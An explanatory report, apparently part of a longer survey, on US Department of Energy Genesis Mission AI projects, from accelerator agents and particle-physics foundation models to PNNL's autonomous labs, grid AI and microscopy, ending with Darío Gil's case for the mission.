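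By late 2026, Osprey was installed at eight facilities. At Argonne's Advanced Photon Source, staff have used it to look for the cause of a beam movement that repeats 60 times a second, the frequency of American mains electricity. The agent can also change the accelerator's settings directly. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) explains why an agent is harder to control on the accelerator than on a single instrument. Each X-ray instrument has its own tools and a queue that lets one program act at a time. The accelerator has a single control system with a few million channels, no natural way to divide it up, and looser protection against conflicting commands. A bad accelerator setting could also disturb every experiment around the ring.

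MOAT's published measures of success are time saved and the number of facilities using the tool. The Department of Energy expects Osprey to answer operators' questions over 100 times faster "once fully deployed". A measure of the extra useful beam time visitors get would also help. Light sources often deliver well over 90% of their scheduled hours already, so better beams and quicker set-up may matter more than fewer breakdowns.

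### SYNAPS-I: X-ray and neutron images

SYNAPS-I aims to analyse images from seven DOE light and neutron sources while experiments are still running. Alex Hexemer of Berkeley Lab leads the team, which also includes Argonne, Brookhaven, Oak Ridge and SLAC. Berkeley Lab's *How a Machine Learning Pipeline Could Accelerate Innovation* (2026) describes two tasks the team is working on.

The first is *ptychography*, a way to make an X-ray image without a lens. A narrow beam scans the sample in overlapping spots, and a detector records the pattern of scattered X-rays at each one. A computer then works out what structure would produce all the patterns. This is possible because the spots overlap, so the structure computed for each shared area has to fit more than one pattern. More than a decade ago, researchers at Berkeley used the method to see structures five nanometres across in a battery material,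 lithium iron phosphate, and learned how defects form as the material changes phase.

The second task is *segmentation*, or marking which parts of an image belong to which object. A battery material may contain millions of grains, and outlining them by hand is slow. Hexemer says existing AI models can segment pictures of everyday objects but "don't work well for scientific data". SYNAPS-I would outline and describe the grains while the researcher is still at the instrument and can examine a crack more closely.

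Berkeley Lab described several years of work when it announced the project, but set no numerical target for speed or accuracy. An obvious test would be to compare the model's outlines with those of several experts, using images from a facility that was not in its training data. The same grain can look quite different in X-ray and neutron images, so a model that does well at one facility may do badly at another.

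### Fusion-FM: magnetic confinement

Shantenu Jha of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory leads Fusion-FM, a planned foundation model for fusion devices that use magnets to confine plasma, a very hot charged gas. Little about its design is public. DOE's infrastructure for the platform includes a digital twin of the DIII-D fusion device in San Diego and Princeton's STELLAR-AI computing system, which is meant to speed up fusion research through detailed simulations, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL-led STELLAR-AI to advance fusion research* (2026). Fusion-FM will therefore presumably learn from both experiments and simulations.

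A fusion model would be most useful if it could predict when a plasma is about to become unstable. If control fails suddenly, the plasma can damage the machine within milliseconds. In 2024, researchers from Princeton University and the laboratory showed that an AI controller at DIII-D could predict one type of instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and adjust the plasma to avoid it. That controller was built for one machine and one problem, but a foundation model could transfer what it learned to other machines.

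The project does not seem to have published a target or a result. Warning time and false alarms would be sensible measures, especially on a device left out of the training data. A future power plant cannot withstand many failures just to supply training data, so its operators would need a model already trained on other devices.

### PROMETHEUS: power plant design

Idaho National Laboratory leads PROMETHEUS, the project for the nuclear energy challenge. Oak Ridge, Argonne and Sandia are partners, along with four universities and more than 20 companies. In February 2026, Idaho also announced a collaboration with Nvidia to run its main reactor simulation programs on Nvidia's chips.

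The project's agents would run those simulations, draft licensing documents and coordinate work between engineers and manufacturers. The AI would also watch running plants for anomalies and recommend actions. The data include decades of DOE's nuclear research and measurements from Idaho's own reactors. Idaho National Laboratory (2026) names two reactors as sources of data for checking digital twins, but one of them, MARVEL, was not yet operating.

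PROMETHEUS has the clearest measures of success among these projects. It adopted the nuclear energy challenge's targets of halving deployment schedules and operating costs. The Department of Energy's more recent targets are to speed up design and licensing tenfold and manufacturing threefold, which may not be enough to halve the schedule. For example, if a reactor takes four years to design and license, two to manufacture and six for work on site, meeting both targets would cut the total from 12 years to about seven, when halving it would mean six.

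For its *Prometheus* project, Idaho National Laboratory promises to record how long a task takes without AI before measuring any improvement, and to publish the tests so that others can repeat them. Recording the baseline first is a good rule because a laboratory that chooses its comparison afterwards can easily pick a slow one, which makes the improvement look larger. Idaho says it built and validated a prototype with its early funding but gives no performance figures. Companies have committed more than $200 million to the project, of which just over $30 million is cash for research at laboratories and universities.

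### MAIQMag: quantum magnets

Oak Ridge leads MAIQMag, which studies magnets whose atoms form thin layers and follow the rules of quantum physics. Yongqiang Cheng heads the team. Its AI estimates how strongly the atoms' magnetic moments pull on each other, which nobody can measure directly. In a simple model, the energy of the magnet is

E = Σ Jᵢⱼ Sᵢ·Sⱼ

where Sᵢ is the magnetic moment of atom i, Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the interaction between atoms i and j, and the sum covers all interacting pairs. A positive J makes two moments prefer to point in opposite directions. Physicists call the full energy formula a *Hamiltonian*, and if they know its J values they can predict much of the material's behaviour.

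Calculating a spectrum from known values of J is relatively straightforward, but working backwards from a measured spectrum is hard because different values can produce similar spectra. MAIQMag combines several kinds of data because two sets of J values that give similar neutron results may give different X-ray results. Shackelford (2026) explains in *Tiled as a Data Broker for MultiModal Multifacility Data* that Oak Ridge supplies the neutron measurements, and SLAC, Argonne and Brookhaven supply the X-ray measurements. The team also uses measurements of how the material responds to a magnetic field.

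The project published *Posterior Inference of Hamiltonian Parameters from RIXS Spectroscopy* in 2026. The researchers simulated X-ray spectra, trained models to infer the interactions behind them, and used measurements of two nickel compounds. The method estimates how probable different values of the interaction parameters are, so a physicist can see when the data don't determine them. The team released its code and a single command that regenerates all the results.

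*Observation geometry for uncertainty-aware Hamiltonian inference and experimental design in quantum magnets* (2026) addresses the same problem with neutron data, though it is unclear whether MAIQMag funded it. The magnet it studies has nine unknown parameters. Trying ten values of each would take a billion simulations, or about 1,900 years at one minute per simulation. The researchers made the search practical by training a surrogate model to predict the spectra.

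### Brookhaven's foundation model

The model that Brookhaven's physicists showed Gil in February 2026 is FM4NPP, the Foundation Model for Nuclear and Particle Physics. *FM4NPP* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results three months before the executive order. Brookhaven paid for much of the work from its own research fund, so this is another project the mission adopted.

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) smashed atomic nuclei and protons together for 25 years, ending on 6 February 2026, the day of Gil's visit. One of its detectors, sPHENIX, has a gas-filled chamber at its centre. A charged particle crossing the gas knocks electrons off the atoms, and the electrons drift to sensors that record where and when they arrive. A computer uses these records to reconstruct a set of points in three dimensions. A collision between two protons leaves hundreds or thousands of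 points, and physicists have to work out which ones belong to the same particle.

Zhang reported Yeonju Go's figure of 300 petabytes as the data used in the study, but Park and colleagues trained the published model on about 11 million simulated proton collisions. At a thousand points per collision and four numbers per point, that training data would come to a few hundred gigabytes, roughly a millionth of the reported figure. The 300 petabytes are probably the archive of data from sPHENIX, which later models could use. Dunlop (2026), a Brookhaven physicist, said in the talk *Treasure* that the laboratory stores 450 petabytes of collider data, about 300 of them from sPHENIX.

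The points in a detector have no natural order, unlike the words a language model processes, so the team divides the chamber into 384 boxes and orders them from the centre outwards. Within each box, it sorts the points by distance from the centre. This keeps most neighbouring points close together in the sequence while following the direction in which particles fly.

The model processes the sequence using a design called Mamba, which carries a running summary from point to point, so doubling the number of points doubles the computation. The transformer, a more common design, compares every point with every other, so the same doubling takes about four times the computation.

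During training, the model predicts the positions of each point's nearest neighbours that lie farther from the centre. Its error is the squared distance between the predicted and true positions. The data needs no labelling because it already contains the true positions. The team then freezes the model and uses labelled examples to train a small *adapter* for each practical task. One adapter groups points into tracks, another identifies the type of particle, and a third marks noise.

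Park and colleagues trained six versions of the model, from 340,000 to 188 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The error fell steadily with size, following a scaling law, but levelled off at the largest version. That version needed 64 GPUs for 72 hours, nearly four times the GPU time of the next largest. The team also trained a version with 5.3 million parameters on shares of the data ranging from 1% to 100%, and the error kept falling as the data increased.

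FM4NPP therefore passes Gil's test over most of the range the team tried, but the levelling off matters for deciding whether to build a much bigger model. The largest model may have had too little data or training for its size, in which case the sPHENIX archive could help. Or it may have approached the floor c in the scaling law. Particles scatter partly at random as they pass through matter, so no model can predict their next positions perfectly. Park and colleagues left the cause for later research.

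The table compares the largest version with the best result from specialised AI models and with the adapter trained on its own. The specialised results in the first two rows come from different models.

| Measure | FM4NPP with adapter | Best specialised model | Adapter alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tracks found | 96.1% | 91.8% | 78.0% |
| Predicted tracks that match a real one | 93.1% | 75.1% | 64.5% |
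| Points with the correct particle type | 90.4% | 77.0% | 66.3% |
| Points correctly marked as noise or not | 97.1% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

The adapter did much worse without the foundation model, so most of the gain comes from what the model learned without labels. The foundation model helped most when labelled examples were scarce. The team also compared FM4NPP with sPHENIX's existing software on long tracks from faster particles, which the existing software handles best. FM4NPP found 99.6% of these tracks and the existing software found 94.6%, so FM4NPP missed less than a tenth as many.

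*Track Finding and Particle Identification Performance with Particle Physics Foundation Models* (Li, Yu et al., 2026), a follow-up from October 2026, reports more mixed results. The improvement was clearest for slow particles. The detector's magnetic field curls their paths, sometimes into several loops, and conventional software often fails to join the loops into one track. FM4NPP made few errors on these particles, which could let physicists study ones that they currently lose.

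FM4NPP identified particles only slightly better than the standard method, which uses the energy a particle loses in the gas. Li and colleagues tested both at speeds where different particles are hard to tell apart. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, FM4NPP scored 0.792 for pions and the standard method 0.774. For kaons the scores were 0.684 and 0.676, and both methods identified protons almost perfectly. The detector limits how well any method can do. FM4NPP's performance is still notable because its original training task was about positions, not energy loss.

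Both studies used simulated data, which is convenient because it records which particle made each point. But a real detector can have faulty sensors and distortions that the simulation leaves out. In addition, RHIC mainly collided heavy nuclei such as gold, which can produce thousands of particles at once. Park and colleagues do not yet know whether their approach will work on these collisions.

Dunlop leads a two-year project to prepare collider data for such models. It will start with simulated gold collisions and release data from real sPHENIX collisions in the third quarter of its second year. A related project, which MIT leads with Brookhaven and Iowa State University, will add a second sPHENIX detector and records from older European colliders. MIT's *Extending FM4NPP Across Silicon Trackers and Lepton Collider Data* proposes a test after six months, when the pretrained model should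 need at most a quarter of the labelled data a new model would for selected tasks. Iowa State University has since announced a mission grant for the work.

### Brookhaven's platform prototype

In February 2026, Brookhaven was also using its accelerator data to build a prototype of the whole Genesis Mission Platform. John Hill, the laboratory's interim director, expected the prototype to be ready within a few months and said it would test "the fundamentals of how to handle these very complicated experiments". It is unclear whether Brookhaven finished it as a separate system or merged the work into AmSC, which lists the laboratory's data centre as one of its infrastructure partners.

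RHIC is a demanding test for a data platform. The collider ran 49 combinations of beams and energies, with upgrades along the way, and nobody can repeat those runs. Dunlop warns that unwritten knowledge about them may be lost as the experimental teams wind down.

### Why scientists joined

Alex Jentsch, who works on RHIC, told Zhang that Brookhaven was "all in" on the mission because research was clearly moving towards AI. Jentsch also said the mission had helped colleagues explore less obvious uses of AI. Scientists want to use their time well, and a new method can be a career risk, so they often "get stuck doing things a certain way". Money and support from the laboratory make it easier to spend months on something that may fail.

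The accelerator teams were attracted by the chance to share the work. Hellert told Fermilab that each laboratory would usually develop its own "standalone prototype". Hexemer similarly argued that the facilities in SYNAPS-I could achieve more by pooling their data and expertise than any one of them could alone. All of these people had already joined, and Jentsch was speaking during a visit by the mission's director, so their views are weak evidence of how many of their colleagues had doubts.

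## Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's projects

PNNL leads one of the platform's 16 early science teams, works on five others, and helps run ModCon and the American Science Cloud (AmSC). On 17 February 2026, PNNL (2026) described three of its projects for the mission: a network of automated biology laboratories, AI for the power grid, and software that lets electron microscopes examine nuclear materials with little human help.

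PNNL called the mission a "monumental expansion" of the kind of work it began with Microsoft in 2024. They were looking for a better solid electrolyte, the part of a battery that lets ions pass between the electrodes. Microsoft's AI models started with about 32 million candidate materials, and further simulations on its cloud computers cut the list to 18 in about 80 hours. PNNL then made and tested one of the best candidates, which replaces much of the lithium with sodium and could reduce the lithium in a battery by up to 70%. Making the material and putting it into a small working battery took months.

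### OPAL and the AMP2 laboratory

The Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories (OPAL) is a project to find and improve microbes, plants and proteins that industry could use, for example to make fuels and chemicals or to extract scarce metals from rock, soil or seawater. PNNL runs OPAL with Berkeley, Oak Ridge and Argonne, and DOE's biology and computing programmes fund it.

PNNL grows microbes and measures them. Berkeley works on linking a microbe's genes to what they do, and Oak Ridge has an automated laboratory for measuring plants. Argonne designs proteins and is building a fleet of robots to make, purify and test them, according to its *Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories*.

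All four need more data. In Berkeley Lab's *Foundational AI Models to Accelerate Biological Discovery* (2026), Paramvir Dehal, a computational scientist on the project, explains that AI has been slower to reach biology because there are fewer datasets on genomes, proteins and metabolism, and researchers have organised them in very different ways. The Protein Data Bank solved this problem for protein shapes, but a protein's shape is not enough to predict how fast a microbe will grow in a tank. OPAL's researchers plan to produce the missing measurements themselves and combine them with decades of older results.

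A microbe's *phenotype* is its observable traits, such as its growth rate or the chemicals it makes. A genome alone does not reliably predict these traits, because temperature, food and neighbouring species all affect which genes are active, so researchers have to grow the microbe and observe it. Scott Baker, who helped develop PNNL's new instruments, says in SCI's *Autonomous labs and AI to boost biotech research* (2025) that scientists have explored only a small fraction of the world's microbial species.

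PNNL's main instrument for this work is the Anaerobic Microbial Phenotyping Platform (AMP2), a robotic laboratory that the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks built for microbes that grow without oxygen. Many of these microbes are useful in industry, but they are hard to study because even a little air can kill them. Researchers usually handle them through gloves built into a sealed box, whereas AMP2 uses robots. Energy Secretary Chris Wright commissioned AMP2 in December 2025, and it began operating the following month, according to PNNL's *Decoding the Language of Plants and Microbes Using AI* (2026).

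OPAL's experiments follow a cycle of four steps:

1. **Design.** Researchers and AI agents choose a microbe and decide what to change, such as a gene, a nutrient or the temperature.
2. **Build.** The team makes the altered microbe, if there is one, and prepares the samples.
3. **Test.** Robots move the samples between stations and time how long each one incubates. Other instruments at PNNL identify the proteins that the microbes have made.
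4. **Learn.** Models analyse the results, and agents use them to propose the next round.

AMP2's robots do much of the manual work in the middle two steps. PNNL does not seem to have reported how many full cycles AMP2 has completed without a person intervening.

In a related project, PNNL is using language models to turn laboratory procedures written for people into automated workflows. A robot cannot follow an instruction to wait until a liquid looks cloudy, for example, until someone replaces it with a light reading and a threshold. Baker leads PNNL's part of the work.

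PNNL reported AMP2's first finding in April 2026. In two months, the instrument had identified biological pathways that matter for recovering critical minerals. This is promising, but PNNL did not say how many experiments were run, how much more metal the microbes could recover, or which microbe was studied. The same article discusses *Pseudomonas putida*, a soil bacterium that helps release rare earth metals from rock, but that species normally needs oxygen.

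The OPAL team is also trying to improve the growth of field pennycress, a cover crop that makes a useful oil and can draw nickel out of the soil. Chris Oehmen, a technical lead at PNNL, wants to develop plants and microbes together because each can help the other grow.

Douglas Mans, who heads PNNL's earth and biological sciences, expects OPAL to find, grow and optimise microbes in "days and weeks instead of years". Robots can test hundreds of conditions at once, but they cannot make cells divide faster, so whether OPAL can meet this goal depends partly on the microbe. If a species takes a week to grow, ten rounds of experiments take at least ten weeks, however many samples each round has. Most of the saving would have to come from making rounds larger and choosing experiments better, so that researchers need fewer rounds.

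Teknovation.biz reports that AMP2 is also a prototype for the Microbial Molecular Phenotyping Capability, a larger laboratory that DOE plans to build at PNNL. University and company teams will be able to compete for time at both. SynBioBeta, a biotechnology news site, expects their datasets to become shared infrastructure for the mission. Users would have to leave their data with the laboratories for that to happen, and visitors to DOE's facilities often do not.

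### Translating between instruments and genes

PNNL leads the early science team FAMOUS (Foundational AI Models for Optimizing and Understanding Biological Systems), which Oehmen heads. FAMOUS has its own funding from DOE's computing programme, but its models and agents are meant to run OPAL's automated laboratories. PNNL's *Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories (OPAL)* calls them the future "nerve center" of the network.

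Oehmen wants a researcher to be able to ask a question using data from a mass spectrometer and get an answer in terms of genes. A mass spectrometer measures the masses of molecules. To identify a protein, researchers cut it into short chains of amino acids, break those chains at different points and measure the pieces. If one piece is 71 units heavier than the next, the extra amino acid is probably alanine. A series of such differences reveals part of the protein's sequence, and researchers can then use the genetic code to work out which stretches of DNA could have produced it.

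Existing software can do this for well-known organisms, usually by looking for a match in a list of known proteins. It works less well when the protein is not on the list, which is common for microbes that nobody has studied.

PNNL is building one language model for mass spectrometry data and another for metagenomes, the mixed DNA of whole microbial communities. It will then train them together with its partners' models, so that the combined model can connect a pattern of mass spectrometry peaks to a gene, a protein sequence and a function. For example, if an unfamiliar protein becomes more common whenever a microbe is taking up nickel, the team could use the model to identify the gene that likely makes the protein, then alter that gene and see whether the microbe takes up more nickel.

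PNNL has not published accuracy figures for the model. A good test would use well-studied microbes that are only distantly related to those in its training data.

### Optimising growth and robustness together

Oehmen also wants the agents to pursue more than one goal at a time. A researcher working alone might look only for the conditions in which a microbe grows fastest, but growth in those conditions may collapse if the temperature changes a little. This matters in industry because a large tank is harder to keep uniform than a small flask.

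The numbers in this example are invented. They give growth in doublings per hour, at the exact temperature and at two degrees above it.

| Condition | Exact temperature | Two degrees warmer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

A search for growth alone would choose A. To include robustness, an agent could give each condition a score:

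score = growth − w × loss

where w is the importance of stability. With w = 1, the scores are 0.30 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.59 for C, so B wins. With w = 0.1 the agent would choose A again, and with w = 10 it would choose C. The data cannot settle the value of w, which depends on how well a factory can control its tanks and what a failed batch costs. People therefore still have to make that choice, or ask the agent for the best condition at several values.

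Measuring robustness also takes more experiments, because each condition has to be tested with small changes as well as at its exact settings. This repetitive work is tedious for a person but well suited to AMP2.

### The power grid

The National Laboratory of the Rockies leads the grid project, GridAI, with Argonne and Oak Ridge as co-leaders and PNNL as one of six supporting laboratories. PNNL and Rockies had already worked together for several years on the National Transmission Planning Study, which looked at the country's future power lines. Researchers expect AI to make such studies much faster.

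GridAI is meant to help with planning as well as daily operation. One of its tasks is *contingency analysis*, which checks whether the grid would stay stable if a component failed. Medeiros Coad (2026) explains in *Genesis Mission's AI-Driven Research To Strengthen US Grid, Supply Chains* that large storms make this harder because they can disable several components at once.

A grid with 10,000 lines, generators and transformers has 10,000 possible single failures, about 50 million pairs and about 167 billion sets of three. At one second per simulation, one computer could check all the single failures in under three hours, but the pairs would take about 19 months. Engineers avoid this by using many computers and checking only the combinations they consider most likely or most dangerous. A fast AI model could screen far more combinations and pass the worrying ones to a full simulation.

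The team plans to combine more than 200 terabytes of open and proprietary data, including records from grid control systems, past disturbances and stress tests. The stress tests are especially important because serious blackouts are rare, and a model trained mostly on data from ordinary days would learn little about them.

Utilities are often reluctant to share data that could expose a weakness in their networks. The U.S. Department of Energy's page on Rockies' work mentions *federated learning* as one solution. Each utility trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the model's internal numbers. The project then combines these changes without collecting the original records. The method still needs extra safeguards because the changes can reveal something about the data.

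PNNL's main job is to connect the AI models with physics-based simulations of the grid, so that the models learn from how power flows. It also works on cybersecurity and on making the models' recommendations easier to understand, so that an operator can check the reason for switching off a line before doing it.

Marcelo Elizondo, one of PNNL's technical leads, says operators can have as little as three hours to make important decisions, such as when reviewing electricity market data. DOE's grid challenge calls for decisions 20 to 100 times faster, which would cut a three-hour analysis to about two to nine minutes. However, the computer's calculations take up only part of the operators' three hours. A faster model would probably be most useful for comparing more options before the deadline, with people still taking time to choose.

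Once the model is trained, grid operators will test how well it supports planning, forecasting and decisions. PNNL has not given a date or a standard the model must meet. The operators could start safely by running it on data from past days, including the days before major failures, and comparing its recommendations with those from their existing tools. They should count missed dangers separately from false alarms. A model that is right 99.9% of the time could still be useless if its few errors come during storms.

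The Rockies laboratory now lists its AI model teams as past work, but Elizondo and Xiaoli Duan, who led PNNL's part of GridAI, have won one of the mission's smaller grants for a follow-up. Their SwiftFlow-EMT project deals with *electromagnetic transients*, changes in voltage and current within a fraction of a second. Solar farms, batteries and large data centres connect to the grid through electronics that can react this quickly. Simulations with longer time steps can miss the effects, while those with short enough steps are too slow for studies of a large grid.

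SwiftFlow-EMT would train a small foundation model on detailed simulations and measurements from test hardware. The model would cover all of a small grid but only the area of interest in a large one, with a coarser simulation handling the rest. Separately, Brookhaven Lab leads a $14 million grant for a grid foundation model, with Rockies as a partner.

### ACMAS: microscopes that choose their next measurement

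PNNL leads Autonomous Characterization of Materials Across Scales (ACMAS) as part of the NNSA's work to modernise the nuclear weapons stockpile. The NNSA wants faster ways of making parts, but it has to show that the new materials behave like the old ones. Two pieces of a uranium alloy can have the same composition and still differ in strength, for instance because one has larger grains or impurities have collected at the edges of its grains. Researchers look for these structural differences under a microscope.

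ACMAS uses *scanning electron microscopes*, which move a narrow beam of electrons across a surface and build an image from the signals that come back. The important details are tiny compared with the samples. Imaging one square centimetre in steps of ten nanometres would take a trillion points. At a million points a second, one image would take more than 11 days, so somebody has to choose which areas to examine closely.

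PNNL is building AI agents to make that decision. In outline, they work in a loop:

1. The microscope takes images across a large sample.
2. Software analyses them for features such as grains, cracks or impurities.
3. An agent uses the results to choose what to measure next.
4. The microscope takes that measurement, and the loop starts again.

The system is supposed to need little or no human intervention, which would free researchers to study why a material behaves as it does. But it will have to record how it chose each area. If the agent keeps zooming in on cracks, the detailed images will contain far more cracks than a typical part of the sample, and anyone who calculated an average from them would think the alloy was worse than it is.

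PNNL's earlier AutoEM system combined AI with a transmission electron microscope, which sends electrons through a very thin slice of material. According to PNNL's *Microscopy for Nuclear Energy Materials*, AutoEM could do in one hour what used to take a team 1,000 hours. AutoEM won an industry award in the same year that PNNL (2024) described models that learn without human labels. Learning without labels makes it easier to combine images with the other readings a microscope takes, such as spectra and diffraction patterns.

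According to Aaron Luttman, the senior adviser to ACMAS, PNNL had been able to process fewer than 10 samples of one of its most important uranium alloys in the previous three years, and is supposed to analyse 10 every three months by the end of the project.

| | Samples | Period | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ACMAS | Fewer than 10 | 3 years | Fewer than 3.3 |
| Target | 10 | 3 months | 40 |

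The target is therefore an increase of more than 12-fold. PNNL does not seem to have published any results from ACMAS since February 2026. Some results may never become public because the work concerns nuclear weapons.

Luttman also said that the NNSA needs to characterise stockpile materials at "orders-of-magnitude faster speeds". One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and two are a factor of 100. The target of 120 samples in three years would be a 100-fold increase only if PNNL had processed about one sample in the previous three years. The target is large enough to change how the laboratory works, but it probably meets only the lower end of the need Luttman described. Luttman may have meant only the microscope, which could speed up much more than the whole process.

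AutoEM's thousandfold saving also suggests that the microscope is not the only bottleneck. Staff must obtain, cut, polish and safely handle a uranium sample before imaging it. If PNNL processes one sample at a time, a 12-fold rise in output is possible only if the steps that AI does not speed up took no more than about 8% of the original time. If they took 20%, even an instant microscope would raise output only fivefold. PNNL would then have to speed up the preparation too, or prepare several samples at once.

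### PNNL's part in running the platform

Court Corley, PNNL's chief scientist for AI, is ModCon's deputy director. Nathan Hodas of PNNL heads ModCon's safety group and co-leads all of ModCon's technical research with Stefan Wild of Berkeley. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, PNNL also co-leads the part of the mission's technical team that works on AI models.

Hodas and Neil Getty of Argonne are writing guidance on how teams should measure scaling laws, to help make Gil's scaling test usable across different sciences. If teams follow the same method, DOE can compare their results. Hodas and Getty began by auditing the early teams' reports and model descriptions to see where they could do such an analysis. ModCon also suggested that applicants for mission grants include scaling projections in their proposals.

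PNNL also helped develop the AI Discovery Engine, which lets a researcher describe a problem in ordinary English and then assembles a workflow from existing models and agents. It selects them using "cards" that describe each one, and there were about 350 cards by May 2026. The engine covers both DOE's civilian tools and the NNSA's, and the team plans to add descriptions of datasets and computers. If a card omits the conditions under which a model fails, the engine may put that model in the wrong workflow.

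*ModCon and AmSC Interconnections* (Corley, 2026), published in May, describes a three-day hackathon where more than 180 people tried to connect their projects to the platform. Nancy Washton of PNNL and a colleague from AmSC turned 95 files of data on critical minerals into 90 searchable tables in under two hours. In another demonstration, an agent moved a training program from Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer to one at Argonne. It fixed six errors along the way and finished the training run in 55 minutes without help.

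Specialists ran these demonstrations with the platform's developers in the room, so an ordinary team might take longer. Corley said that the common login was unfinished and that staff had to approve some users by hand. Agents also sometimes confused a stalled job with a running one, which may lead them to wait hours for a result that will never come or to start the same large calculation twice. ModCon hoped to fix these problems by October.

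Under Robert Rallo and Roger Cass, PNNL leads AmSC's work to connect commercial clouds. This work has become more important since companies pledged large amounts of computing credit to the mission in July and October 2026. Scientists can use that credit much more easily if the companies' computers accept the same login and data as the laboratories' own machines.

### Six early science projects

Argonne leads four of the six early projects, also called seed projects, that PNNL works on.

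| Project | Led by | PNNL's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Biology (FAMOUS) | PNNL | Models that connect DNA with mass spectrometry data |
| Power grid (GridAI) | Rockies | Links between AI and grid simulations, security checks |
| Critical minerals (CM2US) | Argonne | A model of the whole supply chain |
| Chip design | Argonne | Agents that help scientists design chips for their instruments |
| Quantum algorithms | Argonne | AI tools that propose and verify new algorithms |
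| Scientific software | Argonne | Agents that write and improve chemistry programs |

The critical minerals project aims to produce a digital map of the supply chain "from mining to market", as Argonne National Laboratory's *ModCon* puts it. Other laboratories are building several kinds of AI model for the project. PNNL is extending an older program, the Global Change Analysis Model, to cover the steps from extraction to manufacturing. The team will compare the AI models against it.

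A conventional model is a useful benchmark because a complicated AI system sometimes does no better than a much simpler method. But the two models could agree and both be wrong, so the team should also test whether they can reproduce past events, such as the jump in rare earth prices after China cut its exports in 2010.

The chip design project would help with instruments that produce more data than anyone can store. Scientists would describe what they want to measure, and PNNL's agents would use its existing design software to produce a chip that processes the data next to the detector. The software project focuses on programs like NWChem, which PNNL first developed in the 1990s to simulate molecules. Agents would learn from decades of DOE code and write faster versions for modern chips. They also have to verify the new versions, since a chemistry program can run without errors and still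 give the wrong energy.

### The awards of July 2026

On 22 July 2026, DOE announced the mission's first round of Phase I awards, worth $500,000 to $750,000 each over nine months. PNNL (2026) counted 42 that involve its researchers, including 16 that it leads. At those rates, the 16 are worth $8 million to $12 million in total, some of which goes to partners.

The awards suit the laboratory's strengths in chemistry, earth science and energy. Several concern water and weather, and others concern underground processes in uranium deposits, gas fields and geothermal reservoirs. PNNL also leads a project that combines decades of data and expert knowledge on nuclear waste. The laboratory is well placed for this work because it is in Richland, next to the Hanford nuclear site.

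The table gives six of the projects PNNL leads, based on the summaries that PNNL published.

| Subject | Problem | Planned use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Algae ponds | Operators can take 25 days to find out why growth has dropped | A digital twin that finds the cause within 24 hours |
| Uranium mining | The rock between wells is hard to map | A surrogate model that compares pumping strategies |
| Gas wells | New wells reduce the output of older ones nearby | Agents that suggest how to limit the interference |
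| Molten salt reactors | Sensor readings drift in the hot salt | A model that corrects the drift and warns of faults |
| Seasonal forecasts | Mismatched starting conditions cause errors to grow | An agent that adjusts the starting conditions |
| Quantum amplifiers | Experts tune each device by hand | An agent that learns to tune them |

The uranium project uses data from a mine in Wyoming, where operators pump a liquid underground to dissolve the uranium and then pump the solution back up through other wells. Some of the liquid can escape into the surrounding groundwater. The team will train its surrogate model on simulations of many possible versions of the rock, then use the model to search for pumping strategies that recover more uranium with less leakage.

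The algae project has the most precise tests. Its digital twin has to speed up diagnosis, cut the error in seven-day growth forecasts by at least 30% compared with PNNL's existing model, and adapt to a new strain with less than 72 hours of data, which now takes months. The team will check all three on past data that the model has not seen and decide after six months whether to continue. By the ninth month, it plans to confirm the results in a laboratory pond simulator. The 15% cut in the cost of producing algae is a projection from these tests, and an outdoor pond with changing weather and contamination could easily be harder.

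The seasonal forecasting team will compare its agent with uncorrected forecasts and with a simple statistical correction method. The second comparison matters more, because the agent would be hard to justify if the simple method worked equally well.

PNNL's list has since grown to 45 Phase I projects and three of the larger Phase II projects. In October, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reported 297 projects in the mission's first year, so PNNL takes part in about one in six. Other institutions lead all three of its Phase II projects. Berkeley leads the next stage of the MOAT accelerator work, and the University of California, Irvine, leads a geothermal energy project.

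Argonne leads the remaining Phase II project, which continues the work on scientific software. Its team will give AI the same programming tasks with and without the new system. It will then compare how many tasks the AI completes, how much human help it needs, and how long it takes and how much it costs to reach a verified result.

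## Darío Gil's case for the mission at the American Enterprise Institute

Darío Gil made the case for the Genesis Mission at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) in Washington on 24 or 25 February 2026, a week after PNNL described its projects. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the day as Tuesday in its text and Wednesday in its photo caption. According to the article, Gil expects AI to speed up scientific research a hundredfold. The mission's official goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American research within a decade is far smaller.

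### From IBM to the Department of Energy

Gil has a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science from MIT, according to the Potomac Officers Club. He spent 22 years at IBM and became the 12th director of IBM Research, one of the world's largest corporate laboratories. The Senate confirmed him as under secretary by 51 votes to 47 on 18 September 2025, according to AIP's *Civic scientist lecture series* (2025). The vote covered a group of nominees, so the close result is weak evidence of what senators thought of Gil. Energy Secretary Chris Wright put him in charge of the mission two months later.

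Gil starts his argument with what new machines can do, then turns to the science. In a 2026 Scientific American interview titled *Darío Gil*, he called AI and quantum computers "the new scientific instruments of our time" and compared them to the telescope and the microscope.

### An "internet of science"

Gil said at AEI that "for the first time ever we can imagine an internet of science." He explained the comparison more fully in Power Magazine's *The Genesis Mission*, an interview from the same year. In the 1970s, engineers connected a few computers with a new protocol, TCP/IP. Hardly anyone outside the field noticed, but the result grew into the internet. Gil hopes a layer of AI connecting instruments, laboratories and universities will grow in the same way.

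The analogy to the internet is good in one respect. Only approved teams can use the platform, and for their first two decades the internet and its predecessor also served mainly universities, government agencies and their contractors.

The comparison with TCP/IP is weaker for data. TCP/IP cuts a message into packets and puts an address on each, and it works the same way whatever the packets contain. An internet of science also needs agreement, field by field, about what the data mean, which TCP/IP never required. ModCon's standards team has begun that slow work.

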